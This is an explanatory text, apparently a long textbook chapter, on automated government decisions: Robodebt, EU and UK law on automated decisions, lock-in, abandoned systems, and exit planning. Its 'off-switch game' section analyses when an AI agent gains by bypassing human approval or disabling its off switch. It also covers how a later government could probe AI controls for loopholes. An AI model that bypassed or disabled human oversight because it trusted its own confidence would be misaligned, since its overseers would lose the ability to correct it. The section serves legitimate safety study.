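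Secrecy also limited the effect of the tribunal's rulings. First-tier hearings were private and the tribunal didn't publish its decisions, so a claimant in Perth couldn't use a ruling from Sydney. An appeal by the department would have moved the case to a higher tier, where decisions were public, but the department didn't appeal Carney's rulings or similar ones that followed.

Officials had no reliable way to learn from their defeats at the tribunal. The royal commission found that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions and passing important ones to senior staff. The head of internal reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

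If the tribunal rules that an average can't prove a debt, that ruling applies to every debt based on an average. A few hundred such rulings therefore mattered for several hundred thousand debts. They would have been a poor sample only if they had depended on individual facts, such as an employer reporting the wrong amount. The tribunal was divided, but if the department thought these rulings were mistaken, it could have asked a court to settle the question in 2017.

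The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including publishing important first-tier rulings, telling people in plain language when a decision is automated, letting independent experts see the rules and algorithms, and considering a body to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government counted 56 recommendations and accepted all of them, at least in principle.

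It remained unclear how much weight a tribunal ruling carries. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on income apportionment, another method of spreading earnings across fortnights. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) reports that two months later the Department of Social Services announced it would review the affected debts using its own interpretation of the law. The department may have had a respectable legal argument, but the people with those debts were again waiting for someone to take the question further.

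A stricter rule could require an agency, after ten rulings against the same method, for example, to appeal one of them or stop using the method. Robodebt would have reached that limit by May 2017. The agency would also have to publish the number of rulings against the method. Australian law already required officials to pay due regard to tribunal decisions, but nobody outside could see that they weren't doing so. Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues more generally that individual members of the public shouldn't be responsible for finding and challenging unlawful systems.

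### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since 2018, restricts decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. It covers systems that follow fixed rules as well as AI, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably have fallen under it in the EU. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by law.

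When an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Public agencies will mostly rely on the third exception, authorisation by law. That law must include its own suitable safeguards, so what a benefit claimant can demand depends on how the legislature wrote it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has strengthened these rights in two cases about credit scores. In December 2023 it ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates people's credit scores and sells them to lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the company could have said it only supplied a number, and the lender could have said its staff made the decision. The same reasoning could apply to an agency that buys risk scores from a contractor.

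In February 2025 the court ruled on what counts as the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that people can request under the GDPR. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company, has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and a complicated formula isn't enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must put that claim to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The court also suggested that it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The rent claimant could use such an explanation, since "with an income of €1,600 you would have received €300" would show her that the mistake is in the income figure.

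The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, which include AI that assesses whether people are eligible for public benefits:

- Developers must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it.
- Public bodies must assess its effect on fundamental rights before they use it.
- People can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the main elements of the decision.

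The right to an explanation is broader than Article 22 because it also covers decisions that are only partly automated. But an amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including those on oversight and impact assessment, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right depends on a system counting as high-risk, so it is unlikely to help many people before then. The Act also isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt.

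### When an official signs

Britain has replaced its version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, organisations there can make significant decisions automatically, though usually not using especially sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions, let them respond and contest them, and provide human intervention if asked. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that these safeguards don't apply when a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, even if AI strongly influenced it.

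Under British rules, the rent claimant would have the safeguards if the agent cut her award with no official involved. She would not have them if an official meaningfully reviewed and approved the same award, even though the amount would be just as wrong. She could still ask for reconsideration and appeal, as with most British benefit decisions, but she might never learn that software chose the income figure.

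A token review doesn't count as meaningful human involvement in Britain or the EU, but it is hard to prove that a review was token. A claimant can't see how long the official spent on her case or how often that official disagrees with the software. The SCHUFA ruling makes this less of a problem in the EU, because a score can itself count as a decision if whoever acts on it "draws strongly" on it, but the ruling sets no numerical threshold for that phrase.

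Huq, writing in December 2026, argues that British courts already have a way to examine decisions that an official signs. It comes from a 1976 dispute over grammar schools in Tameside. The education secretary ordered a newly elected council to go ahead with comprehensive schools because he doubted that it could select grammar school pupils in time if teachers refused to help. He hadn't found out whether the council could manage without them, and he lost in court. Since then, public authorities have had a duty to take reasonable steps to get the information they need.

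Huq would extend this duty of inquiry to the software. An official who relies heavily on a recommendation should check the facts of the case and also have some basis for thinking that the system is suitable and reliable. The more the official relies on the system, the more the authority should inquire into it.

The argument that an office did not inquire enough is promising, but courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this test is strict enough for AI. An office that had never considered overtime might pass it, but one that had lost 29 tribunal cases over the same calculation would find that much harder. The claimant would also have to pay for a court case and know enough about the system to say what the office failed to ask.

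Australia's tribunal does not need to settle who or what made a decision, because it "stands in the shoes" of the agency, considers all the evidence, including new evidence, and makes the decision again. Appeals about social security are free, and half of the cases involving the benefits agency finish within 16 weeks, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. For someone who has kept her payslips, this is probably more useful than the European rights to an explanation or to human intervention, because she leaves with a new decision. Those rights are more helpful earlier, when she doesn't yet know what went wrong. Neither approach makes an agency correct the same mistake in other people's cases.

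### When the decision depends on everyone else

The rent claimant's award has a reason, even if it is a bad one: the agent used her pay for March. An optimiser that shares out places among many people may not have a reason of this kind. Suppose a city has one place left at each of three schools and wants to keep the children's total travel time as low as possible:

| Minutes to | School A | School B | School C |
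|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Ben | 15 | 40 | 45 |
| Chloe | 30 | 25 | 20 |

The best allocation sends Amina to School B, Ben to School A and Chloe to School C, for a total travel time of 55 minutes. Amina's parents may well object, because she lives closer to School A than Ben does. She goes to School B because Ben's other options are worse than hers, so facts about Amina alone cannot explain the result.

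Now suppose Chloe's family moves, and her journeys become 30, 5 and 40 minutes. Chloe should then go to School B, but the others can be placed in two ways, each with a total of 60 minutes. Amina can go to School A and Ben to School C, or the other way round. Amina's journey will be either 10 minutes or 40, although nothing about her or Ben has changed. The only explanation for which she gets is how the program breaks ties.

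The city can still tell Amina's parents something useful about the original allocation by running the search again with her fixed at School A. The total journey time would rise from 55 minutes to 70, because Ben's journey would grow by 25 minutes while hers shrank by 10. The city can also tell them that she would have got School A if her journey to School B had taken more than 35 minutes. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation, and her parents can check it against the bus timetable.

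In a real city, moving one child might affect a long chain of other families. The city could tell Amina's parents how much the total journey time would change, but if it listed everyone else's journey times, they might work out where other children live. It can break ties by lottery and publish the method in advance, so that parents can at least check that nobody chose the winner.

Correcting a mistake is harder than explaining the result. Suppose the city's map still shows a bridge that has closed, and Amina's journey to School B really takes 45 minutes. If she appeals successfully, a new search gives her School A and sends Ben to School B, which lengthens his journey from 15 minutes to 40. The city could hold back a few places for appeals, but some children would then have to wait for a school. It would be less disruptive to send every family its journey times before the search and ask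 for corrections.

Checking the data wouldn't help parents who disagree with the objective itself, perhaps because they think the longest journey matters more than the total. An individual appeal is a poor way to argue about that. They would have to challenge the formula together, as the families in Boston did, preferably before the city has assigned every child to a school.

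## Changing, stopping and replacing a system

If the parents persuade the city to drop its formula, the city still has to find every child a school by September, and the people who used to do this by hand may have moved to other jobs. *Lock-in* is a state in which changing or leaving a system is so difficult or expensive that those formally in charge rarely do it. Although they still have the legal power to switch the system off, they can't do the work without it.

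### How leaving gets more expensive

Suppose the rent office's agent lets seven officials do the work of 34. The office saves 27 salaries of €60,000, or €1.62 million a year, and pays €620,000 for the software, so it is €1 million better off.

At first it could easily go back. But every year a third of the remaining former caseworkers leave the city's service. The office could retrain one who is still there for €5,000, while hiring and training a new one costs €40,000. Every year one more office also connects its software to the agent's records, and each connection would cost €200,000 to replace. Leaving is worthwhile if:

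yearly harm from the system > yearly saving + cost of leaving ÷ number of years officials look ahead

| Years in use | Former caseworkers still available | Cost of leaving | Harm needed, looking two years ahead | Harm needed, looking ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | €135,000 | €1.07 million | €1.01 million |
| 1 | 18 | €650,000 | €1.33 million | €1.07 million |
| 2 | 12 | €1,060,000 | €1.53 million | €1.11 million |
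| 3 | 8 | €1,400,000 | €1.70 million | €1.14 million |

If the agent's mistakes do €1.5 million of harm a year, a manager who looks two years ahead would stop using the agent after one year but not after two. A manager who looks ten years ahead would stop at any point in the table. How far ahead managers look therefore matters as much as the cost of stopping. The harm also falls mostly on claimants, while the cost of stopping comes out of the office's budget. If the finance ministry has already spent the yearly saving elsewhere, a manager who stops after three years has to find €2.4 million in the first year.

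The last two columns also show how much the supplier could raise its yearly price before the office would be better off leaving a harmless system. If only the supplier understands the software, the office has to pay the supplier and wait even to change one rule, such as how the agent averages income.

Managers may not notice that their staff have lost the skills to take over. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied a firm that stopped using software for fixed-assets accounting, which tracks the value of things like buildings and equipment. The loss of skill became apparent only once the software had gone. Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets* reports that the accountants couldn't do the task without it, which caused major problems for clients. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) adds that workers and managers may both fail to acknowledge such a loss. The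 evidence comes from accounting, but a benefits office that relies on an agent for years could easily have the same problem.

### Systems that governments dropped

Lock-in isn't absolute, because governments do abandon systems. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled, paused or banned. Of these, 31 were already in use, nine had reached a trial, and three were still in development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums that came before any known use, mostly of facial recognition. The researchers recorded every factor that contributed to each decision:

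| Factor | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Officials' doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigations | 24 |
| Legal action, including bans by city councils | 19 |
| Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical reviews by government bodies | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |

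Officials usually made the final decision, but often under outside pressure. Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had faced critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge.

Redden and colleagues found their cases by asking experts and searching public documents, mostly in 2020, so they will have missed systems that agencies dropped quietly. They also had no comparison group of harmful systems that stayed in use. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) identified 91 abandoned AI systems, public and private, in a database of incidents. Organisations had dropped 85% of these after deployment, but the true share is probably lower, because a system that never reaches the public rarely causes a recorded incident. Their review of earlier research lists many ordinary reasons for stopping, such as poor data, high costs and the loss of a senior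 sponsor.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against algorithms, of which 24 succeeded. That success rate isn't typical, because the researchers chose cases with plenty of public information. In most of the 24, the organisation itself decided to stop using the algorithm. Oregon's human services department, for example, dropped a tool for screening child welfare calls two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. When a court or regulator had to force the decision, it took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers spent 2,000 hours on the case and over $40,000 on experts to win a settlement for people whose home-care benefits an algorithm had cut.

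Secrecy can delay a campaign against a system. Pittsburgh used a predictive policing algorithm for over a year before the public found out. Only 18% of countries require governments to disclose their algorithmic systems, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026).

### What a shutdown leaves behind

If the rent office switches off its agent, the office's records may still list the claimant's income as €1,900, and other offices may go on using that figure. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that systems leave such traces in data, routines and staff skills, as well as unpaid compensation and disputes about who was responsible. The evidence for this is limited. One of Frimpong's two cases is a hiring tool that Amazon dropped, and Frimpong accepts that nobody has documented any lasting effect on the company's hiring.

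The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a much stronger case. Authorities took children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases as an indirect result of the families' debts and troubles with the state, and turning off a risk model couldn't return them. In 2021, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

Johnson and colleagues found that most organisations didn't reconsider old decisions after abandoning an algorithm. An exception was Britain in 2020, where exam boards withdrew the grades an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead. They could do this because the assessments already existed. A benefits office with no record of what claimants originally submitted would find it much harder to replace its old decisions.

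### The off-switch game

The costs so far come from people and organisations. As Maier and colleagues warn, a capable AI agent might also resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a machine that aims to benefit a person but doesn't know for certain what that person wants. It is considering one action, worth U to the person, where U may be negative:

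| Machine's choice | If the person would allow the action | If the person would switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The machine gains from waiting if this quantity is positive:

average of [π(U) × U] − the larger of 0 and the average of U

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −10. These are the average results for different levels of confidence that it is good:

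| Machine's confidence | Act at once | Wait for a person who is always right | Wait for a person who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

A person who never errs stops only harmful actions, so the machine loses nothing by waiting for that person's decision, and it gains if it is uncertain whether its action is harmful. If the person sometimes errs, waiting helps in this example only when the person is right more often than the machine's estimated accuracy. A machine with 95% confidence in its action does better by bypassing a person who is right 80% of the time. Bypassing the person is good for them if the 95% figure is accurate, but an inaccurate figure makes it dangerous.

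A designer can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a machine that is too uncertain will keep asking and be too inefficient to help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the machine can learn about the person's wishes only from whether the person presses the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide.

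Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that the machine may also bypass a perfectly rational person if each knows something the other doesn't. In their example, the person knows which of two operating systems a computer runs, and the machine knows which one a piece of code suits. The four combinations are equally likely:

| | Old code | New code |
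|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits for the person's decision, the person should allow the code only on the new system, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the machine runs old code at once and waits only with new code, the average rises to 1.75. Giving the person more information doesn't always make the machine wait more often, but if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely decide alone.

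Part of this applies to a government department. Reviewers there also miss mistakes, and an agent that treats its objective as certain has no reason within that objective to accept correction. But the game assumes that the machine and the person have the same goal, whereas the department, its supplier and its claimants have different interests. Most government software also cannot disable its own off switch.

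For a department, the model's most misleading assumption is that the machine can be stopped without loss. If switching it off meant a loss of 12 for the person in the first example, even a perfectly rational person would put up with a harm of 10, so waiting would be worth no more than acting at once. Lock-in can therefore make an off switch useless even if the machine does not resist.

### Who prepares the choices

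An official might make every decision and still have little control. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that formal authority can stay with the person who signs, while practical power moves to whoever selects the documents and drafts the options. Niu takes the idea from imperial China. Under the Ming dynasty, secretaries attached a draft reply to each document, and the emperor could approve it or write another. He usually approved the draft because he had so many documents to read. An AI system that searches the files and drafts a recommendation could gain similar influence.

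Niu tests one implication with data from ten wealthy democracies between 2016 and 2024. When a country's online public services improved, a public database was less likely to record any AI incident there the next year. A rise of 0.1 in the index of online services, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a fall of about ten percentage points in that likelihood. This could mean that smoother administration hides failures or that it prevents them, and Niu accepts that the data can't separate the two. The estimate is also imprecise, and a second method that gave a clearer result used only six of the countries. The database also includes systems outside government, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when a minister relies on AI.

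Better evidence for the mechanism comes from the Dutch student grants office, where officials ended up pressing a button. San Francisco's school system is a counterexample, since officials there could add their own constraints. Whether officials lose power seems to depend on how easily they can ask for something the system didn't offer.

A department could measure whether a system's drafts narrow a minister's choices. For 30 of the 300 recommendations the minister receives each year, an official could write a separate set of options without seeing the system's draft. If the minister often picks an option the system left out, its drafts have been narrowing the choice. The department should also keep a record of the documents the system found but didn't show.

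### When another government inherits the controls

Good controls on AI could also help a later government misuse it. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) notes that an agency can use unpredictable AI only if it has stable tests of what is acceptable. That government could use the same tests to learn what they allow. It could redraft and resubmit an order until it passes, even if the order is meant to punish opponents.

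Suppose 1% of such drafts would pass, do serious damage and stay in force long enough to matter. If attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.99^(number of attempts)

Ten attempts in one office give a 10% chance of at least one success. Ten attempts in each of 20 offices raise that chance to 87%, and limiting each office to two attempts reduces it to 33%. The government needs only one success, so a system that seems safe in one office may be risky across a whole state.

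Peterson's model also implies that standard rules can help at first and do harm later. Early rules make open abuse easier to detect. Once most open abuse is visible, further standardisation adds less protection but still makes the tests easier to learn. Later governments may repair only part of the system, because they inherit it at full scale and each further change takes more effort than it seems to be worth.

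This mathematical argument uses no data, and its conclusion depends on its assumptions. Clearer rules can also shrink the grey area that a hostile government would exploit, and Peterson accepts that this could cancel the effect. A new government might not need to search for loopholes. The simulated American tax audits suggest that a government that controls a confidential formula could change whom it investigates in a single step.

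Peterson recommends limiting how many drafts political leaders can test, separating the people who run the tests from those who carry out the policy, and reversing abuses quickly. Publishing every change to an objective would also help. These measures would also slow a new government elected on a promise to change the policy, and their designers cannot know which kind of government will come next.

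### When someone outside holds the switch

An agency can also lose a system it wants to keep. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this as part of a de facto licensing system, although the president's order on advanced models disclaims any licensing requirement.

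If the rent office had depended on one of those models, it would have lost its agent for 13 working days. Its seven officials could have handled 84 of the 400 daily claims by hand if they were still in practice, leaving a backlog of about 4,100. Officials outside the United States would have had no say in when the model came back.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerns the supplier's power over its customer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September an appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority agreed with the government that Anthropic's ability to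 influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

A supplier's limits on use can protect citizens from their own government, but they also let a private company decide what an elected government may do with a tool it depends on. A legislature can put important limits into law so that they apply to every supplier and remain in force when contracts change.

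### Preparing to leave

An *exit plan* sets out who will do the work if the system stops, how the agency will get its data back, and who will warn the offices that use its outputs. Frimpong's proposed checklist for the period after a shutdown includes preserving records of past decisions, compensating people and naming who remains responsible. Frimpong expects agencies to adopt it only if regulators or contracts require it, and nobody has yet shown that it works. An agency can at least test its own plan by working without the system for a day every few months. Columbus, Ohio, was able to give up its new school bus software because it still had the old system.

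*Fallback staffing* keeps people in practice. If the rent office handled 5% of its claims by hand, it would need about two more officials, costing €120,000 a year, or 12% of what the agent saves. Rotating the work would maintain the skills of all nine officials, and the office could regularly compare their decisions with the agent's. During an outage, they could handle 108 claims a day. That would barely reduce the backlog, but it would cover all the urgent claims if there were 100 a day.

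Public ownership of the software would let an agency change a rule without a supplier's permission. A supplier also can't suddenly withdraw a model that runs on the agency's own computers under an irrevocable licence. But the agency then needs its own experts, and it can become as dependent on them as on a supplier. The Dutch traffic fines agency became dependent on its developers.

An *expiry date* ends a system's authorisation unless someone renews it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests one for public systems that make decisions about people. Managers then have to make a decision they might otherwise postpone, but renewal is a formality if the office has no other way to pay rent support. The first expiry date should therefore come early. After one year, the rent office would have about 100,000 decisions to examine, and 18 of its 27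 former caseworkers could still come back.
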